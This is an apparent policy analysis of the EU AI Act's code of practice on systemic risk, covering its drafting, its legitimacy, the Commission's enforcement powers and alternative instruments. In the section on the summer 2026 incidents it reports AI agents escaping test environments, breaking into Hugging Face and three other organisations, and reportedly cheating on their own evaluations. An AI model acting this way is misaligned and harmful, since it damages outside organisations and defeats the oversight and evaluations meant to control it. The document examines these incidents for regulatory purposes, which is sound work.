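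According to Peukert, most of the 13 people who wrote the code were affiliated with institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa, although the code is meant to protect EU residents. An expert's employer is a poor guide to the quality of their judgment, and it would have been strange to ignore experts in the countries where much of this research happens.

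The Act does not clearly provide for experts to write the code of practice. Article 56 mentions them only among those who "may support the process", but in practice they drafted the code. Peukert knows of no other EU instrument below the level of legislation that officials have outsourced to independent experts in a similar way. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, for example, companies or their associations usually write the codes of conduct, and they take responsibility for them.

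Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, only twelve days after the consultation closed with 427 submissions. Participants could join four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with systemic risk: how to identify and assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally. The AI Office had planned to appoint a chair to coordinate all four groups but did not.

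The participants never voted on the code. Standards bodies have to look for consensus when they write a harmonised standard, but the code's chairs could adopt a rule even if most participants rejected it, and Peukert reports that this happened. There was a good reason to let them, since a search for consensus among 1,000 participants in less than a year might have produced no code at all, or one with very little in it. But nobody can defend the list of risks by saying that the participants agreed to it.

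The chairs also had to sign a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without written permission from the AI Office. They published reasons with each draft, including their reasons for shortening the list, but the public can't find out from them who pressed for the change on discrimination or what the AI Office advised. By 2030 the Commission should have reviewed the code at least twice, so the people taking part in those reviews may not know how the first list came about.

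The declaration binds the chairs, however, not the Commission. Anyone can request the Commission's own documents under the EU's rules on public access, which the two organisations used in the 2024 case. The Commission can refuse on several grounds, but the chairs' promise to keep quiet is not in itself one of them.

### Do companies define the risks they create?

Developers of general-purpose models had better access to the chairs than anyone else. The AI Office invited them to separate workshops, while other participants met the chairs mainly in four plenary sessions where few people could speak. Anyone could ask for a private meeting, but the chairs decided whether to hold one.

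Peukert defends this arrangement. Article 56 distinguishes between providers, who may "participate" in drawing up a code, and everyone else, who may "support" the process. Only providers have duties under the code, and they know their technology best. These are good reasons to hold workshops with providers, but weaker reasons to give so little speaking time to groups that represent people the models may harm.

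Carey's more fundamental criticism is that lawmakers left the meaning of systemic risk open, and the companies whose models create the risk then took part in defining it. Those companies have most of the technical expertise, so they may be able to limit which risks count. Carey expects them to favour risks they can measure and model, and cites the demotion of fundamental rights in the code's third draft as an example. Drawing on research into online gambling, Carey also warns that an industry can use a code to develop a morality of its own.

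Carey wrote while the experts were still drafting the code, and the argument fits some parts of the final version better than others. Companies did not write the list of risks. The four specified risks were already in the first draft, although large developers' published safety policies may have influenced the drafters.

The drafters kept manipulation and dropped discrimination, and the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" explain that choice better than ease of measurement does. Researchers have measured bias in language models for years, while companies still struggle to define a threshold for manipulation. If the drafters had simply preferred whatever is easiest to measure, they would have made the opposite choice.

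Carey's argument is much stronger for risks outside the four, such as discrimination. Under the open route, the company that creates a risk decides whether it counts as systemic, at least until the AI Office disagrees.

Providers also had influence because the code needed their signatures. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all refused to sign, the safety chapter would have had few users and the Commission's project would have failed. Peukert thinks the text published on 10 July 2025 already reflected the "red lines" of all the main actors, since signing and approval would otherwise have taken longer than three weeks. A company can therefore shape a code without drafting any of it, by making clear what it would not sign. It is not publicly known whether any company did this with the list of risks.

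### Who is responsible for the list

Peukert finds that the code has "relatively solid input legitimacy". In political science, input legitimacy depends on whether the right people had a say in a decision, and companies, experts, the Commission and the member states on the AI Board all supported the code. But Peukert considers accountability unclear, because no one voted and no single actor controlled the drafting, signing and approval.

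| Who | Part in the code | Why it is hard to hold them responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The 13 experts | Wrote the text | They had no power to give it legal effect and may not discuss the details |
| The AI Office | Chose the experts and ran the process | It can say that the experts were independent |
| Providers | Commented, attended workshops and signed | They did not write the text |
| Other participants | Commented and attended plenaries | They had no vote and less access |
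| The AI Board | Advised, then assessed the code as adequate | It joined late and shared the decision |
| The Commission | Assessed the code as adequate | It endorsed a text that others had written |

Suppose a woman is turned down for forty jobs because of a biased model, and she asks why its developer did not have to assess discrimination in every case. The developer can refer her to the code, the AI Office can refer her to the experts, and the experts can refer her to their published notes. Each answer would be accurate, but none of the three would be accepting responsibility for the decision not to require that assessment.

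Because Peukert took part in the process, the favourable half of this verdict deserves some caution, while the critical half is more persuasive. Peukert finds the strongest support for the code's legitimacy in the positive assessments by the Commission and the Board, but also writes that both bodies "rubber-stamped" the outcome. It is hard to see how they could have refused, since the duties for providers were about to begin and a negative assessment would have left companies without any endorsed way to comply. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence of the code's legitimacy.

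*The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), a comment from the British policy institute Chatham House, is more positive. It praises a "transparent, inclusive process" and says this offers a "playbook" for making democratic decisions about AI. It also reports complaints from civil society groups that American technology companies had privileged access, and from others that the drafting was too fast and too technical to follow.

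It is fair to call the process "inclusive" if that means a great many people could comment. The word "transparent" fits the drafts, all three of which the Commission published, but not the workshops or the chairs' work. Chatham House itself recommends that the AI Office and the chairs help produce a public report on how they designed the process, including which meetings should be open and how to deal with lobbying. Such a report would be a good way for the chairs to speak despite the confidentiality declaration, because the AI Office can give them permission.

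The Digital Omnibus has made it somewhat clearer who is responsible for the next version, because the Commission can no longer say that it shared the decision with the Board. The Parliament now knows whom to question about the list. The Commission will also have had much more time to consider the text than it did in July 2025.

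## How the Commission can enforce duties about loosely defined risks

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that has "intentionally or negligently" infringed the Act, but not one that has only broken the code of practice. The Commission therefore has to connect whatever went wrong to one of the Act's own duties. For systemic risk, that duty is nearly always in Article 55, which depends on the open definition in Article 3(65).

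The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The same limit on fines applies when a provider obstructs the Commission, for example by ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to its model. The Commission can fine a company for this without showing that any risk was systemic, so these may well be the easiest cases to win.

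### The powers in force since August 2026

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Does it have to identify a systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | No |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Not on the first ground |
| Request mitigation measures (Article 93) | When an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | Yes |
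| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Not expressly |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or obstruction | Only for breaches of the duties on systemic risk |

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents that a provider already has to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. That would include a signatory's reasons for leaving discrimination off its list of systemic risks. The Commission must give the purpose and legal basis of each request. A provider's lawyers may write the reply, but the provider remains responsible if it is wrong.

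The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let the Commission demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's parameters and the infrastructure that runs it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see which tests the evaluators run. This is a sensible precaution, because a provider that knew the tests could train its model to pass them.

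Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but oddly doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission needs an evaluation that raises serious concern before it can make a provider add a safeguard against a systemic risk, but the article doesn't expressly require one for taking the model off the market. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted a recall to be easier to request than a safeguard, and the Commission would struggle to justify a recall as "necessary" if a filter would have been enough.

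The procedural rules also let the Commission take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must find a prima facie infringement, meaning one that the evidence supports at first sight, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has used an implementing act to add to the law, which the treaty doesn't allow. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the new rules only settle the procedure.

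Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the breach or, if the breach is continuing, within five years of the day it ends. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

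The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it uses most of these powers. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks about corrective measures, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Where the law is unclear, both sides may prefer this to a court case that either could lose. *Regulating AI Agents* points out a practical limit on enforcement, which is that the Commission still has to coordinate with national authorities when it takes coercive measures inside a member state.

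### What a clear legal basis requires

EU law requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, so that companies can tell in advance what might lead to one. Broad wording can meet this requirement, partly because large companies can afford legal advice on what a rule probably covers. The Commission has long fined companies for "abuse" of a dominant market position, for example, although the treaty gives only examples of abuse. But a company has a stronger defence if it could not reasonably have foreseen how the Commission would read the law. How much stronger depends on which risk the company neglected and what it knew at the time.

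### A signatory that handles a specified risk badly

In the earlier biology example, a signatory's model reached the first risk tier in the company's Framework, which required a filter on dangerous advice. Suppose the company released the model without the filter.

The Commission would have to show that the company had failed in its Article 55 duty to mitigate a possible systemic risk, and had been at least negligent. The broken commitment is good evidence of both points, though it doesn't prove either by itself. The company had written down that such a model needed a filter, so it could hardly argue that nobody could have known one was needed.

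The company could answer that it had used another safeguard that worked just as well, such as identity checks for anyone asking about dangerous organisms. It could also argue that its own tier was stricter than the Act. That argument is legitimate, because a company can miss a cautious target and still comply with the law. If the Commission fined companies simply for missing their own targets, they would all have a reason to set easier ones.

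The need for a clear legal basis helps this company very little, because Recital 110 of the Act names biological weapons, the code defines the risk, and the company set the threshold itself.

It would help more if the neglected risk were manipulation. The Commission would then have to show that the company's tests or safeguards were inadequate, not just that the company had no tier, and there is no agreed test for manipulation to compare them with.

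If the Commission fines a company, Article 101 requires it to take account of any commitments the company made in a code of practice. The article doesn't specify whether these commitments should lower or raise the fine. The guidelines mention leniency only for commitments a company has carried out, so a company that promised a filter but didn't add it is unlikely to get much of a reduction.

### A signatory that excludes discrimination

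The second signatory supplies its model to forty recruitment firms and has concluded, through the code's open route, that discrimination is not a systemic risk. The Commission has more to prove here, because it must show that discrimination was at least a possible systemic risk for this model and that the company failed to assess it properly. But since Article 55 covers "possible" systemic risks, the Commission doesn't have to prove that the bias really was systemic.

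The strength of the Commission's case depends heavily on the measurements. Suppose the model wrongly marks down 15 in 100 applicants who use a dialect, a much weaker model wrongly marks down 5 in 100, and the company never checked. The Commission then has a strong case even on the narrow reading of "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The customers' plans and published research on bias should have prompted the company to test for this problem.

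If the company measured the bias, found 5 in 100 for both models and kept a record, it has a good defence. The Commission could win only with the broad reading, which the wording of the definition supports less well. The need for a clear legal basis helps a company most in this case, because the company followed a process that the Commission had found adequate and had no official guidance that equal bias in a weaker model was irrelevant.

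If the rates are equal but the company never measured them, it may still have broken the duty to assess the risk. Any fine would probably be small, since an assessment might well have led to the same decision.

The Commission has given companies some warning about fundamental rights. Its press release of 30 July 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, gives the code's four specified risks and "threats to fundamental rights" as examples of the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. A company that had never considered discrimination would find it harder to claim surprise after reading this. But a press release doesn't bind anyone, and this one doesn't explain when a threat to rights is specific to advanced capabilities. It also groups threats to fundamental rights with the four specified risks, although the code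 requires signatories only to consider such threats.

Rather than fine the company straight away, the Commission would do better to have the AI Office test the model first. The office could send it thousands of pairs of job applications that differ only in dialect and measure how differently it treats them. If the result raised serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could request specific mitigation measures. A company that ignored the request would risk a fine and could no longer claim that it didn't know what to do. It could still argue in court that the bias was not a systemic risk and that the Commission had no right to make the request.

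The AI Office would first have to hear about the problem. Its public complaint tool only covers AI systems that it supervises, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model. So the woman turned down for forty jobs couldn't use it to report a recruitment firm's product built on another company's model. Recruitment firms have their own channel for reporting the developer, but a report would draw attention to the bias in the products they sell. An employee of the developer could use the whistleblower tool, and would probably know more than anyone else about why the company had excluded discrimination.

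### A non-signatory with its own list

The third company has refused to sign the code and has left manipulation off its own list of risks. To win, the Commission has to show that manipulation was a possible systemic risk for this company's model and that the company's measures didn't meet the duties in Article 55. Showing that the code includes manipulation isn't enough.

However, the company must first demonstrate its "alternative adequate means" of compliance. If it sends nothing, the Commission could plausibly treat that as a breach in itself. But the Commission has to show what is wrong with a serious explanation before imposing a fine. The experiment in the earlier example, in which the company's model was barely more persuasive than a much weaker one, would be a strong answer.

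The need for a clear legal basis protects the company if the Commission objects only that it used different categories or had no tiers, because the Act doesn't require the code's categories or any tiers. It protects a company much less if that company left out biological weapons or cyberattacks. "Adequate" is also vague, and the Commission might argue that a company wanting more certainty could have followed the code. That argument would be risky because it comes close to making a voluntary document compulsory.

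In practice, the AI Office may already judge all providers by the code, even those that haven't signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the office expects them to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the Commission fined a company for doing neither, it would have a good ground for appeal, because the Act requires compliance with its own duties, not with the code's chapters.

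### Enforcement so far

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on companies to answer its questions voluntarily. On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, it sent providers of general-purpose models a "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, and the requests were more complex than their title suggests.

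Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, gave more detail in two speeches in October. She said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. The AI Office can ask about all of these without first settling what counts as a systemic risk.

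The office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its evaluation unit at 36 staff, presumably the AI safety team of 38 mentioned earlier. That is about one person for each of the roughly 33 models that had passed the computation threshold by July 2025, and a thorough evaluation can take weeks. Outside experts can help, but the unit would still have to choose a few models to evaluate.

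Critics want faster action. After the OpenAI agent compromised Hugging Face, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, described Europe's response as "silence". Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". One of them, Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". Touzet thinks the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. It could start with cyber risks, in Touzet's view, but should not ignore dangers that have yet to cause a visible incident.

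The Commission also has political reasons for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Most companies with the most capable models are also American. A first fine based on a disputed reading of systemic risk would be easier to attack, politically and in court, than one for withholding information.

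By early December 2026, the only public steps the Commission had taken under these rules were requests for information. That is slow given how quickly AI is developing, but not unreasonable for an office that has to prepare cases for court.

### The AI agents that entered outside systems

The first formal proceedings may concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

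*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into both companies. The companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Either month would still fall within Touzet's first six months.

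The incidents involve two of the four specified risks. Loss of control fits more clearly, because no operator asked the agents to attack outside organisations. According to Stan, OpenAI's models did so to cheat on their own evaluation. Cyber offence also applies if attacks on one organisation and on three count as large-scale under the code's entry for that risk.

Both companies have signed the code, so these cases are closer to the first example than to the other two. Recital 110 mentions control problems and offensive cyber capabilities, which makes it hard for either company to argue that such risks could never be systemic. The companies would probably dispute whether the Act applies to a laboratory test.

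### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

Article 2(8), in the text published by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't cover either incident, because both happened during testing. A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute supports their argument by stating that the exclusion also covers research aimed at a product. The purpose is reasonable, since developers need to be able to test a dangerous ability before release without breaking the law.

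The arguments that the exemption doesn't apply vary in strength. One is that Article 2(8) doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents certainly affected the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A test that got out of a laboratory by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

The wording of Article 55 also suggests that some events before release matter, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as from its release and use. Otherwise, the word "development" would mean very little. But the companies can reply that Article 55 applies only to providers of models on the market. On that view, a provider must consider how development created risks in the model it sells, while the Act doesn't regulate the tests themselves.

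The release date may matter more than either argument, because the exemption covers only testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's incident involved two models, one of which Stan calls a flagship. If that model was already on sale in the EU at the time, the exemption probably doesn't cover tests of it, though it would still cover tests of an unreleased model.

The Commission would probably do best to accept that the exemption may cover the tests and to investigate the models the companies were selling. An agent that leaves its test environment provides evidence about similar models already in use. The Commission could ask whether each company had considered this danger in its risk assessments and whether it had updated them after the incident, as the code requires after serious incidents. The people who described the planned investigations to Bloomberg reportedly suggested more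 broadly that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is easier to challenge because the exemption protects internal research.

OpenAI may also have a defence based on timing. The incident at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, and the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before that date. It can't say it had no warning, because the duties in Article 55 had applied for almost a year when the incident happened, and lawmakers had published the fines in 2024. The timing argument also wouldn't cover a breach that continued into August, such as keeping a model on sale without updating its risk assessment.

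## Other ways to define the risks and keep the list current

The Commission could enforce Article 55 more easily if a binding text named the systemic risks, because companies could not then defend shorter lists of their own. Lawmakers have written binding lists in other fields, and the AI Act gives the Commission several instruments besides the code. These options differ in whether they bind companies that don't sign anything, how fast they can change, how much control elected bodies have, and how precise they are.

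| Instrument | Binds non-signatories? | How fast it can change | Democratic control | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | No | Nine months of drafting for the first version, then a review at least every two years | Weak: no vote in the Parliament or Council | Four named risks, with tiers that companies set |
| Annex III of the AI Act | Yes | Months within its eight areas, longer for a new area | Strong | High: names particular uses |
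| Article 34 of the Digital Services Act | Yes | Only by amending the law | Strong | Low: names broad kinds of harm |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only by amending the law | Strong | High on severity, low on probability |
| Commission guidelines | No, but they show how the Commission reads the law for everyone | About four months in 2025 | Weak | As high as the Commission wants |
| Harmonised standard | No | Six years on average | Weak | Potentially very high |
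| Common rules by implementing act | Yes | Probably months, but only if the code is inadequate | Medium: national governments can block them | As high as the Commission wants |
| Delegated acts under the current Act | Yes | Drafting time plus three to six months | Medium: the Parliament or Council can block them | Can't list risks at all |

### Annex III, a list of uses

Annex III names uses of AI systems in eight areas. One entry covers software that filters job applications, so it clearly includes the biased hiring tool from earlier sections. RTR's *Companion legislation*, an overview by the Austrian telecoms and media regulator, explains that the Commission can add, change or remove entries by delegated act. A new use must be at least as risky as those already listed and fall within one of the eight areas, so adding a ninth area would require a new law. The Parliament and the Council each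 have three months to object to a change, and either can extend that period by another three.

Even this list doesn't fully settle which systems are high-risk, because a system on it is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm. Lawmakers told the Commission to publish practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

Uses are easy to list when a product's seller decides what it is for. A general-purpose model has no single use, so an annex for models would have to list risks instead. Lawmakers could still have written one on the same plan, with a few compulsory risks and a power for the Commission to add others that meet set criteria. Such an annex would bind every provider, and the Parliament could block a bad entry. It would probably do better than the code on every measure except how soon the first version was ready.

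Creating an annex on systemic risk now would mean amending the Act, which can take less than a year. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, the Council gave its final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the changes applied from late July. In those eight months lawmakers also agreed on the new ban on sexual images. But they had a deadline, because the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply in August. An annex on systemic risk would have no such deadline and would reopen the dispute over discrimination, and the original Act took more than three years.

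### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, a list of harms

Article 34 applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues divide the risks it names into four categories:

- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

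Non-discrimination is one of the rights that the article mentions by name, so every large platform has to assess it.

The Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks is binding but vague. Hacker and colleagues cite critics who object that the law has no core definition of systemic risk, which leaves the term's meaning open to political pressure and negotiation with the platforms. Hacker and colleagues still think the law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The Commission can quickly add detail through guidelines, as it did for election risks in March 2024, about ten weeks before the European Parliament elections.

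A broad binding list, with the details set out in guidelines, would suit the AI Act well. A provider could not drop a whole category by arguing about the word "specific", and the Commission could update the details without new legislation. But providers would have to assess harms such as discrimination even where their models were no worse than older ones.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so ChatGPT is already subject to Article 34. The newsletter summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who sees the Digital Services Act as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. OpenAI therefore has to assess discrimination in ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, even if it can exclude discrimination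 under the AI Act.

The designation covers the service but not a model that OpenAI sells to recruitment firms through an API. The Digital Services Act also does not regulate how developers build and train models. Böswald recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that builds a model into a designated platform or search engine is presumed to have met the Act's corresponding duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Loss of control is probably such a risk, since none of the Digital Services Act's four categories describes it.

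### SB 53, a list with numbers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, puts figures on the harm. As signed in September 2025, it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

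- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This is close to three of the code's four specified risks, but narrower. It leaves out manipulation, and its entry on cyberattacks, unlike the code's, doesn't cover a model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge.

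SB 53's figures are easier to apply after an accident, when the victims can be counted, than before a release, when the developer has to decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material". The law gives no figure for that. In the weapons calculation from an earlier section, each successful attack killed 1,000 people, far above the threshold of 50, but the likelihood of an attack was uncertain. The model added either a 2.8% or a 0.28% chance of one each year, depending on how many attackers could complete the remaining steps. SB 53 doesn't specify whether either probability is material.

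Only California's legislature can change the definitions in the state's law. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. Its recommendations don't have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

Federal action can also make a state law unenforceable. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and OpenAI still wrote its May 2026 framework partly to comply with SB 53.

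### Commission guidelines

Guidelines are the quickest formal instrument. The Commission announced its guidelines on general-purpose models in March 2025, consulted the public in April and May, and published them in July. They don't bind the courts, but RTR notes that the Commission often commits itself by issuing them.

Commission guidelines can't add to Article 3(65), but they can explain it, and that could settle many questions. For example, the Commission could say that it will treat bias as "specific" to advanced capabilities if a model's error rate is at least twice that of a much weaker model. Signatories and non-signatories would then know what to expect, which is what the AI Office wanted when it suggested in December 2024 that the list might belong in guidelines.

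The drawback of guidelines is that the Commission decides alone. The Parliament can't block them, and no committee of member states has to approve them. This seems acceptable for a technical question such as how to compare two models, but it would be much less acceptable if the Commission used guidelines to decide that discrimination is never a systemic risk.

### Harmonised standards

A standard would give companies the most certainty, and RTR notes that the presumption of conformity is available for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems.

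There is no public sign that the Commission has requested such a standard for general-purpose models. In May 2023 it asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, such as risk management and human oversight, all for AI systems. The deadline was 30 April 2025. In October of that year CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. In the spring of 2026 the European Commission still described the standards in development as focusing "specifically on high-risk AI systems".

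Setting a European standard takes six years on average, and the Commission wants to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). A standard requested in January 2027 would arrive in 2033 at the current average, or in 2031 if the Commission meets its target. Any list of dangerous capabilities written at the start of that process would be badly out of date by the end.

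A standard also wouldn't answer the complaints about how the experts drafted the code. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the Commission to make the work on AI standards more transparent. Standards bodies are well suited to settling how many volunteers a biology trial needs or what the control group may use, but poorly suited to deciding whether every developer must assess discrimination.

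### Common rules and common specifications

The binding common rules that Article 56(9) allows make sense as a fallback if a code fails, but they are a clumsy way to keep the list of risks current. To add one risk, the Commission would have to reject the whole code, and signatories would lose their endorsed way of complying until the new rules were ready.

Article 41 provides for common specifications, which are similar to standards. The Commission can adopt them for the duties in Article 55 if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline, or deliver one that does not adequately address fundamental rights. Following the specifications would bring the same presumption of conformity as following a standard. A provider could use another method but would have to show that it worked at least as well.

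This route is interesting for critics of the code's treatment of discrimination because weak protection of rights is itself a ground for using it. But the Commission has to request a standard first, and it doesn't seem to have requested one for general-purpose models.

### Delegated acts

RTR lists ten powers in the Act to adopt delegated acts. Four concern general-purpose models:

- the computation threshold, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it (Article 51(3))
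- the criteria in Annex XIII for designating a model (Article 52(4))
- methods of measurement and calculation for technical documentation (Article 53(5))
- the contents of that documentation, in Annexes XI and XII (Article 53(6))

The Commission can use the first two to change which models belong to the upper level, but none of the four lets it name a risk that the providers of those models must assess. Lawmakers would have to create that power, and the treaty would require them to settle the essential elements themselves.

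The power over documentation could still be useful. Annex XI already requires providers of models with systemic risk to describe how they evaluate their models and what they found. The Commission could also require them to report tests of a particular ability. A provider that has not signed the code would then have to report such tests to the AI Office on request, although the rule would not by itself make the ability a systemic risk.

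### How the code's list can change

Article 56(8), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation" of codes, particularly as standards emerge. The European Commission says the office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. New technology, changing risks or experience with the rules could lead to a formal update. The office may also propose a streamlined procedure.

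In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who wrote the chapter urged the Commission to publish an updating mechanism together with the code. They wanted regular updates about every two years, with a lighter process than the original nine-month one, and emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases. The Commission's questions page, last revised on 20 July 2026, gives neither a start date for the first review nor any emergency procedure.

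The Act also doesn't specify who should write a revision of the code or whether a company that signed the 2025 text is committed to a later one. The Commission would need to assess the revised text as adequate before anyone could rely on it. Since the code is voluntary, a signatory that disliked a new entry on the list could presumably leave. A more demanding revision may therefore lose more signatories, which gives large developers some influence over the next list as well.

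In the meantime, some parts of the system can still change. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must reassess its Framework at least every twelve months and consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the following year. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The AI Office can also advise signatories informally. At the task force meeting in July 2026, it gave a presentation on how data on the use of released models can inform risk assessments, according to CADE. Such data could lead a company to add a risk to its own list long before anyone amends the code.

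### A test case: AI that does AI research

Automated AI research shows how well these arrangements keep up with a fast-moving capability. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the AI Office included the automation of AI research in a review of new technology for the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society.

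The final code treats automated AI research only as a possible source of systemic risk and a possible cause of loss of control. The four specified risks therefore don't clearly cover a case where automation enormously speeds up a laboratory's research while people still approve every step.

A signatory could still add faster research through the open route. The code's examples include the concentration of power and economic security, and a company that pulled far ahead of its rivals could affect both. The risk would easily count as specific to high-impact capabilities, since weaker models can't lead research. A significant effect on the Union market is also plausible. The requirement that the impact can spread across the value chain is harder to meet. If a laboratory uses the model internally, its customers receive the models that come out of the research, not the research itself. A provider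 could make a respectable argument for excluding the risk on that ground.

The quickest way to deal with this argument is for the AI Office to publish guidance. The office could state that harm from successor models counts as spreading across the value chain, or that people who can no longer keep up with a model's research are no longer reliably directing it. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with such guidance, and a short statement would need no vote and might take only weeks. The Scientific Panel could also prompt signatories by publishing findings from its October meeting on recursive self-improvement.

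Guidance would leave the decision with each company. Only a revised code could make automated research a fifth specified risk, with a compulsory measurable tier. If the AI Office limited the revision to this one entry and began early in 2027, it could plausibly finish within the year. Companies that haven't signed the code could still interpret Article 3(65) for themselves. To reach them, the Commission could issue formal guidelines, which would take about as long, or amend Annex XI so that every provider in the upper level had to document its tests of models' ability to automate research.

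Signatories may have to act before any of this. The code lists a material change in how a company develops its models as a reason to reassess the Framework early, if the company can reasonably foresee that the change will make a systemic risk unacceptable. Handing a quarter of the research to an AI is surely a material change, but the company itself judges whether it can reasonably foresee an unacceptable risk as a result.

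The Act excludes models that a laboratory keeps for its own research and never puts on the market, so none of these instruments clearly covers them. Neither a fifth entry in the code nor guidelines would change that. Although SB 53 doesn't list automated research as a danger, it goes further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to get the same information about unreleased models.
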